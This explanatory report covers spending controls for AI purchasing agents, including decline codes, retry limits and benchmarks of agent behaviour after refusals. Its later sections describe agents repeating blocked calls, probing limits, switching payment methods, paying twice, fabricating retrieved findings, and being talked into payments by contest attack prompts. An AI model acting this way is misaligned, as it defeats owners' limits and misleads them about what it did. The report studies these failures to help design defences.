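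Three trade groups estimated that retailers would lose $1.6 billion at first and another $759 million a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *SNAP recipients in five states will be banned from using assistance*. About 250,000 stores accepted SNAP in mid-2025. If the estimate covers all of them, that is roughly $6,400 per store at first and $3,000 a year after that. The groups represent the businesses that would bear these costs and wanted clearer rules and more time, so they had reason to emphasize the expense.

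So far the costs don't seem to have driven many shops out of the program. In the year to June 2026, the number of authorized stores fell by about 8 percent both in the ten states that had introduced restrictions and in states with no approved restrictions, according to *Short-Run Impacts of SNAP Restriction Waivers on Beverage Purchases* (Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas, 2026). The paper's statistical tests found no significant effect of the restrictions.

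The restrictions also made SNAP recipients more likely to feel judged when paying and to see their state's policies as disrespectful or as taking away personal freedom. Allcott and colleagues, who surveyed recipients before and after the rules began, found modest increases of 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations. Fortune's *5 states to ban soda, candy, other snacks from SNAP recipients* (2025) quotes Marc Craig, a recipient in Iowa who was living in a car and expected the rules to increase the stigma at the register.

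### Early effects on what people bought

Many economists expected the restrictions to change little, because most households spend more on groceries than they receive from SNAP. The shopper in Utah can pay for the $2 cola in cash and use the SNAP card for something else. Allcott and colleagues asked 336 researchers for predictions, and 29 percent expected no effect on purchases of the restricted drinks.

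Allcott and colleagues compared grocery receipts from about 15,000 SNAP households in states with and without restrictions and found that purchases of the restricted drinks fell by 12.4 percent, or about 34 cans per person a year. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas studied a different group of 5,073 households and found that soda purchases fell by 13 percent. The shopping rewards company Ibotta found that SNAP shoppers' purchases of candy and sugary drinks declined about twice as fast in the first states with restrictions as in other states, according to BakeryandSnacks' *SNAP restrictions are reshaping sugary food purchases* (2026).

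Some shoppers switched to drinks their state still allowed. Where a state restricted only soda, other sugary drinks and fruit juices replaced about 39 percent of the calories people cut.

None of these studies measures how accurately tills apply the rules. Purchases of restricted drinks fell by 43.6 percent on receipts that included an EBT payment. The remaining purchases do not necessarily mean that the tills made errors, because the data label a whole receipt by its payment method. If the shopper in Utah paid for the coffee with SNAP and the cola with cash, the cola would still count as part of an EBT purchase even though the till had worked correctly.

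Both research teams think the restrictions worked partly because people treat SNAP money as a separate budget for approved food. When SNAP stops covering soda, some people buy less of it instead of paying with other money. An AI agent may not budget this way. If its owner gives it two cards and tells it to buy cola, restricting one may only change which card it uses.

### What made item-level checks possible

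Shops had little reason to build these systems on their own. A USDA rule that took effect in 2016 required every state to adopt electronic WIC benefits by October 2020 and use a national database of product codes. USDA's *WIC EBT Operating Rules 3.0* (2024) apply to everyone who supports the system. The South Carolina Department of Public Health says each shop in the state needs a certified till or a separate device leased from the state's contractor.

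An agent's card lacks most of this support:

| Condition | WIC | SNAP restrictions | Health FSA | General-purpose agent card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared product list | Each state's approved list | Barcode lists in some states | SIGIS list | None |
| Certified tills | Yes | Shops update their own | SIGIS certification | None for item checks |
| Legal duty | Federal and state rules | Condition of accepting SNAP | IRS rules | None |
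| Payer with leverage over shops | The state authorizes each shop | USDA can remove a shop | Shops need the system or an exemption to take the cards | Usually one small customer among many |

The product list may be the hardest part to replace. One WIC list serves every participating family in a state, so it is worth maintaining. A company with varied purchases, such as coffee one day and printer ink the next, would have to write its own list and update it as manufacturers changed their packaging and barcodes.

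For repeat orders, a company could copy WIC's design and allow two bags of a particular coffee per month, identified by barcode. This is less practical when the company wants the agent to find something new, because the company would have to do much of the searching itself to list the acceptable products in advance. For the ink cartridge, the buyer might be able to use the printer manufacturer's list of compatible models, but no such list exists for "a good gift for a client".

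SNAP's block-list is easier to adapt because the buyer only has to list what the agent must not buy. But the dispute over granola bars suggests that even a simple word like "candy" needs a detailed definition before a till can apply it.

### Who would vouch for an agent's basket

Some newer checkouts let agents and shops exchange order details as structured data, so an item list could accompany the payment without a cashier or scanner. This would avoid much of the cost of new tills, but someone would still have to check that the list was right.

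The agent is a poor choice because its list would repeat its own mistakes, as with the optional line items in Stripe's Link.

The shop is better placed to identify the item because it knows which product it plans to send. Suppose the buyer stores the code for the black cartridge and a quantity of one. Before payment, the shop sends a digitally signed copy of the basket, and the buyer's software compares it with the stored order. The software could then reject a color cartridge at the same $32 price without relying on the agent's description.

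A shop that didn't want to reveal the basket to the card issuer could follow the FSA model. The buyer would send the shop a list of allowed codes, and the shop would return only the eligible subtotal. The buyer would then have to trust the shop to check items against the list correctly, as well as to describe its products honestly.

A shop earns money from the sale, so its own description of the items may not be enough. A seller of counterfeit cartridges could attach the code for a genuine cartridge. Maine requires cashiers to scan the actual product, but that rule has no easy equivalent online, where the product may be in a distant warehouse when the agent pays. The buyer could check the delivery against the signed basket, but only after the payment.

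Someone would therefore have to test shops and penalize those that sent false item data, much as USDA does with its undercover purchases. Visa or Mastercard could do this by making accurate item data a condition of accepting agents' payments. Merchants might resist, since pharmacies looked for ways around the FSA requirement even when refusing meant losing customers' tax-free spending. A large company that orders enough from a single supplier may have more success asking it to give agents an account that shows only approved products, which would stop a wrong purchase before payment.

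## Benchmarks and incident records on agents whose payments fail

A decline stops one payment, but the agent still has a task to finish. It may ask its owner for help, try another shop or look for another way to pay. Its choice depends partly on what it can learn about why the payment failed.

### What an agent learns from a decline

Suppose the agent looking for a black ink cartridge finds the right one for $29 on a general marketplace. The issuer declines the purchase because the buyer limited the card to office-supply and electronics stores. The issuer knows which rule the purchase broke and sends a two-character response code back through the network. The code usually reaches the marketplace's payment processor, but the agent sees only the checkout page.

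The table lists the Visa codes most relevant to card limits, with examples of declines that could produce them. Its sources are Stripe's *A complete list of card decline codes*, a processor's guide to *Visa response codes* and Cielo's *New retry codes for Visa*.

| Code | Meaning | Example on an agent's card | Can the merchant retry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Suspected fraud | An order that looks automated | Yes |
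| 61 | Over the amount limit | A $46 cartridge on a card capped at $39.99 | Yes |
| 65 | Over the activity limit | A third purchase on a card that allows two a day | Yes |
| 9G | Blocked by the cardholder | A marketplace outside the owner's allowed categories | Yes |
| 5C | Blocked by the issuer | A gambling site, if the card program bars all agents from gambling | Yes |
| 57 | Not permitted | None since October 2026, when Visa reserved the code for its own use | No |

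Code 57 used to be the clearest way for an issuer to decline a type of purchase. In October 2025, Visa began replacing an issuer's code 57 with the generic code for "do not honor", according to *Changes to Visa response codes* (2026). TabaPay's *Visa Response Code Updates* says issuers can't use 57 at all from October 25, 2026. The newer codes 9G and 5C are more specific, but the issuer has to choose the right one.

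Many checkout messages don't explain why a payment failed. Stripe's *Card declines* says that issuers label most declines as generic and discuss the details only with their cardholders. Stripe also tells shops to hide some reasons from the customer, such as a report that the card is stolen. Some messages are more specific. The Access Group's *Payment declines and failed transactions* lists "Your card does not support this type of purchase" for a card that doesn't work in the merchant's category. An agent could infer from this message that it should look for a different kind of shop, but not which kinds the buyer allows.

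An agent that sees only "card declined" can't tell whether it chose the wrong seller, exceeded the budget or did nothing wrong. A payment can fail through no fault of the agent when, for example, a bank such as Chase blocks agents altogether.

The issuer could give the agent the reason directly. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a similar system, the Open Agent Passport, which checks an agent's action before it runs. If the check refuses a payment, the agent's software receives a code such as "limit exceeded" or "merchant forbidden" and an explanation in plain English. A precise reason makes it easier for an agent to comply, but an agent that keeps trying to make the purchase can also use it to identify which rule is blocking the payment.

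### Network limits on repeated attempts

Visa and Mastercard limit how often a merchant may retry a declined payment:

| Type of decline | Retries allowed |
|---|---|
| Visa, issuer will never approve | None |
| Visa, issuer can't approve at the moment | 20 in 30 days |
| Mastercard, "do not try again" (US and Canada) | None on that card at that merchant for 30 days |
| Mastercard, general threshold in most regions | 10 in 24 hours and 35 in 30 days |

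Visa charges merchants for retries beyond its limits. On April 25, 2026, it raised the fee from 15 to 25 cents per retry for cross-region payments in several markets, according to *Changes to Visa system integrity fees* (2026). Mastercard's fee ranges from 30 to 55 cents per excess attempt, according to IXOPAY's *Mastercard TPE Excessive Authorizations Fee*. PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties* still gives Visa's older limit of 15 retries.

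In January 2026, Mastercard stopped merchants in the US and Canada from avoiding one of its penalties by retrying a payment with a different amount, according to TabaPay's *Important Updates to Mastercard Merchant Advice Code (MAC) Program Standards*. Elavon (2021) had told merchants that Visa planned a related rule requiring them to keep key data consistent when they retried, but Visa hadn't yet set a date. Such a rule would address the practice in the Halifax case, where a gambling company resubmitted declined payments under a different category code.

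These limits give an agent's owner little protection, because the merchant pays the fees and a new seller generally starts a new count. If the agent tried to buy the cartridge at five shops, and each shop followed its first request with all 20 retries that Visa allows, the issuer would receive 105 requests. An owner who wants a firm limit on attempts has to set it in the agent's own software or on the company's server.

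Retries can also lead an issuer to decline legitimate charges later. Stripe recommends no more than eight retries, because the issuer may treat further attempts as fraud. An agent that keeps retrying a forbidden purchase might therefore have a later, permitted purchase declined.

Repeated attempts at different amounts, known as limit probing, could also reveal a limit that the owner hadn't disclosed. Nobody seems to have published data on how often agents do this. A company could search its own records for a decline followed soon afterward by requests for other amounts on the same card.

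### What the agent can do next

After the marketplace purchase fails, the agent has several options. A rule on the card limits only some of them:

| Reaction | Effect of the card's rules |
|---|---|
| Stop and ask the buyer | None needed |
| Retry at the same shop | The category rule declines the purchase again |
| Buy from a different seller | The category rule and cap still apply, but neither checks the product |
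| Split the order into smaller payments | A monthly cap limits the total, but a per-purchase cap doesn't |
| Use another payment method | None |
| Tell the buyer that the order went through | None |

Changing sellers may be the right response. An office-supply store in an allowed category sells the same cartridge for $32, which is within the budget. But the agent might buy a $32 cartridge for a different printer because that store's checkout accepts the card, in which case a false block would have led to an over-permission.

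After a payment fails, switching to another payment method is the hardest reaction to control, as with gamblers who move to another bank's card. Ordinary checkout messages encourage it. Stripe advises shops to ask a customer whose card fails to try again or provide a different payment method. Pay.nl's *Response Codes for Card Payments* tells merchants not to retry after code 9G and to request another card instead. This advice is sensible for a shop whose customer wants to pay, but an agent that followed such a prompt would bypass the limits its owner had set.

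The owner can give the agent only one way to pay and also tell it to stop after a declined payment and ask what to do. Measuring how reliably a model follows that instruction requires experiments.

### How models respond to other refusals

No published test seems to give an agent a restricted card, decline a purchase and record what the agent does next. The closest studies block actions other than purchases.

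*LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a guardrail that refuses an agent's tool calls when they break a rule. When the refusal gave no explanation, agents often repeated the same call. One small model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls for 141 different forbidden actions. When the refusal also included what was missing, such as a confirmation from the user, blocked calls across five models fell from 983 to 719. The agents met the requirement and completed the action 48 times instead of 34, but they still recovered from only 9.1 percent of the denied actions. Overall task success rose from 68.9 to 70.9 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

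The wording of a refusal can matter as much as the reason. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool refused to return results, and the researchers counted how often agents declined to answer instead of guessing. For the two agents that usually complied, the rates were:

| What the tool returned | Agents that declined to answer |
|---|---|
| A soft warning | 29.2% |
| A bare refusal | 79.5% |
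| An explanation | 83.7% |
| A direct instruction | 92.5% |

A third agent, Search-R1, almost never gave up. After a refusal, it searched more often and then answered anyway. In 72 percent of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning described a finding it had not retrieved. A purchasing agent that did the same might report a completed order when the payment had failed. The search tasks involved no money, but the results suggest that a card program should send a clear instruction with the decline.

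Models did much better when the refusal came from the person in charge. One part of *DelegationBench* (2026) gave models from five families a policy and a task, and let them act or ask for approval. They acted without a required approval in 2 of 600 cases. When they asked and were refused, they took the forbidden action in none of 268 valid trials, so the true rate in such conversations is probably below 1.4 percent.

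A checkout error is much less explicit than an owner's "no", so the agent may treat it as a technical fault and look for a way around it without deciding to disobey. The DelegationBench result is therefore encouraging for a company that has its agent ask after every decline, but it doesn't show that the agent will ask when it sees only a failed payment.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks that people had written in a contest to talk a live payment agent into paying. At one level of the contest, 809 of 1,293 prompts led all 14 models to request a payment. Each of those requests ended in a payment to the only recipient that the level allowed. This supports enforcing the limit with a check outside the model, although Uchibeke's company sells such a check. The benchmark doesn't measure what an agent tries after the check refuses a payment.

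### Retries and double payments in Agentic Commerce Bench

Retrying a payment is risky when the first one went through but the agent didn't receive confirmation. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) includes this problem in a test of fraud-detection software. The agents in the test pay over x402, a protocol for buying data or services one web request at a time.

In the benchmark's traffic, 20.3 percent of payments fail, agents retry 70 percent of the failures, and 65 percent of the retries pay twice. Those retries don't reuse an idempotency key, a label that lets a seller recognize two requests as the same payment. These rates would produce about 9 double payments per 100 attempts (0.203 × 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.092).

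These figures describe how the researchers generated the traffic, and no AI model decided whether to retry. Srivastava and Paul say they measured the 20.3 percent failure rate and took their settlement figures from 1,068 real payments, but they don't say whether they also measured the retry and key-reuse rates. Only six agents made the payments in their production data, and one made 81.6 percent of them, so even the failure rate may mostly reflect one customer's software.

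Cards carry a smaller risk of this kind, because a genuine decline moves no money and a successful retry pays only once. A lost confirmation could still lead to two charges. Stripe has a decline code for a second payment with the same card and amount submitted "very recently", and advises checking whether the first payment exists. An agent that retried the next day might avoid triggering that code.

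Srivastava and Paul's detectors flagged 3 percent of purchases outside an agent's usual category, compared with 6.5 percent of ordinary traffic. The 3 percent is about one session out of 32, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points, so the difference is not meaningful. The detectors did no better than chance on these purchases, but this is little evidence of how well a card's category rule would work. The detectors were designed to flag suspicious patterns while keeping false alarms low, whereas an allow-list declines every purchase whose code isn't on it.

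The software did much better at detecting overspending and duplicate payments. It flagged 90 percent of sessions that went over an agent's limit and 410 of the 411 in which an agent accidentally paid twice. For card payments, a company's server can also catch duplicates by checking order numbers.

Reviewing flagged payments by hand makes little sense at the prices in this benchmark. The median payment is $0.007, so a $1 review costs 143 times as much as the purchase. On a $50 office order, the same review would add 2 percent to the cost. Srivastava and Paul, whose company sells related tools, agree that the problem disappears for agents that spend whole dollars. Asking a person after a declined card payment is therefore usually affordable.

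### Paying twice in Agent Money Benchmark

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 real models on the same 80 tasks. In each task, an agent used USDC, a dollar stablecoin, to buy data from simulated sellers within a budget, and then submitted an expense report.

When sellers asked for a second payment for data the agents had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. They also accepted a price above the seller's published one in 60 of 343 encounters. Neither trick involves a declined payment, but an agent whose payment has just failed also needs to check its receipts before it pays again.

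Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied for the best result, each passing 79 of the 80 tasks with no payment or budget errors. GPT-6 Luna passed only 45 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. A company that switches its agent to a cheaper model could lose more money even if the card's restrictions stay the same.

One task shows why a card limit wouldn't necessarily help. Both Claude models had a budget of $0.024 and had spent $0.012 when a seller asked them to pay again for a document:

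| | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Next purchase | Same document from another seller, $0.010 | Second payment to the first seller, $0.001 |
| Total spent | $0.022 | $0.013 |
| Result | Passed | Failed for paying twice |

A cap of $0.024 would have allowed both choices, but a card locked to the first seller would have allowed Sonnet's payment and blocked Opus's. Sonnet also spent less in total, so it failed for paying an improper charge, not for the cost of this task. The same habit would be expensive on a $500 order.

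Chen and colleagues ran each model once per task, so small differences between models mean little. They also operate the gateway the models ran through. Still, 52 repeat payments in 108 encounters is strong evidence that many current models don't reliably check what they have already bought, at least with these sellers.

### Runaway bills and a scripted spending limit

Real incidents show what repeated attempts can cost. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which AI agents overspent. Almost all the evidence comes from problem reports on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The money went on running the models rather than on goods, since providers charge for the text a model reads and writes.

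Khan also included 47 related entries, such as requests for a missing budget feature. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, although two people who sorted the same entries by cause agreed only moderately. The largest single loss was about $2,150. Because Khan searched for failures, the catalogue shows that these loops happen in many systems but not how often.

A card with a $500 monthly cap would have limited a provider to collecting that amount through the card each month. But if the provider bills after use, the company might still owe the rest. Such a cap is safer in the software that sends requests to the model, because that software can stop the loop before the company incurs the cost.

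That software has to keep count correctly when several agents share a budget. In one of Khan's tests, agents spending from the same budget at the same time overspent in all 30 runs with a simple counter, because each could check the balance before the others' spending appeared. With a counter that made them take turns, they never overspent in 30 runs. The delay of up to 30 seconds in Stripe's card totals could allow similar overspending.

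In *APEX*, Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026) simulated a bank-payment service and tested a spending limit of $10 per request and $100 per day. With the limit on, total spending fell 27.3 percent, from $550 to $400.

The size of that reduction depends on the test's design. The whole $150 reduction came from two scenarios in which a script tried to spend $200 and $150 against the $100 limit. If a script had tried to spend $1,000, the reduction would have been much larger. The result confirms that the limit worked, but it can't be used to predict how much a company would save.

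Uddin and colleagues also report a success rate of 52.8 percent for legitimate requests. That number is the plain average of six scenarios, and two of them were attacks that the system was supposed to block:

| Scenario | Success rate with the limit on |
|---|---|
| Normal requests | 50.0% |
| Overspending | 66.7% |
| Reused payment token | 0% |
| Forged payment token | 0% |
| Token used before it expired | 100% |
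| Repeated request for the same payment | 100% |

The 50 percent figure for normal requests is more useful. The system approved the first ten requests of each run and blocked the next ten because the budget had run out. If the owner wanted all 20, those ten blocks would be false blocks. Because a script stops or continues as programmed, APEX also provides no evidence about whether a model would ask for more money, wait until the next day or find another way to pay.

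### An experiment with declined cards

A direct test could use simulated shops and test cards, so that no real merchant paid retry fees. Each agent would receive a task such as buying the ink cartridge, and the card would decline its first attempt. The researchers would vary three things:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Whether the buyer wanted the declined purchase | Yes; no |
| Message the agent sees | "Card declined"; the rule it broke; the rule and an instruction to stop and ask |
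| Second payment method | None; a card that the owner has reserved for something else |

That makes 12 combinations, so running each one 300 times would take 3,600 runs per model. If an agent never used the reserved card in the 300 runs of a combination, its true rate of use for that combination would probably be below 1 percent.

The researchers would record every attempt, including changes of seller or amount, and check whether the agent bought the right cartridge. They would also compare its final report with the payment records, since an agent that wrongly reports success may be harder to catch than one that gives up. In separate runs, they could approve the payment but hide the confirmation to measure how often agents pay twice.

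Some runs should have no decline, as a baseline. If agents bought the wrong cartridge in 4 percent of those runs and in 10 percent of the runs where the card had blocked the right cartridge, the false block would account for about 6 of the 10 percentage points.
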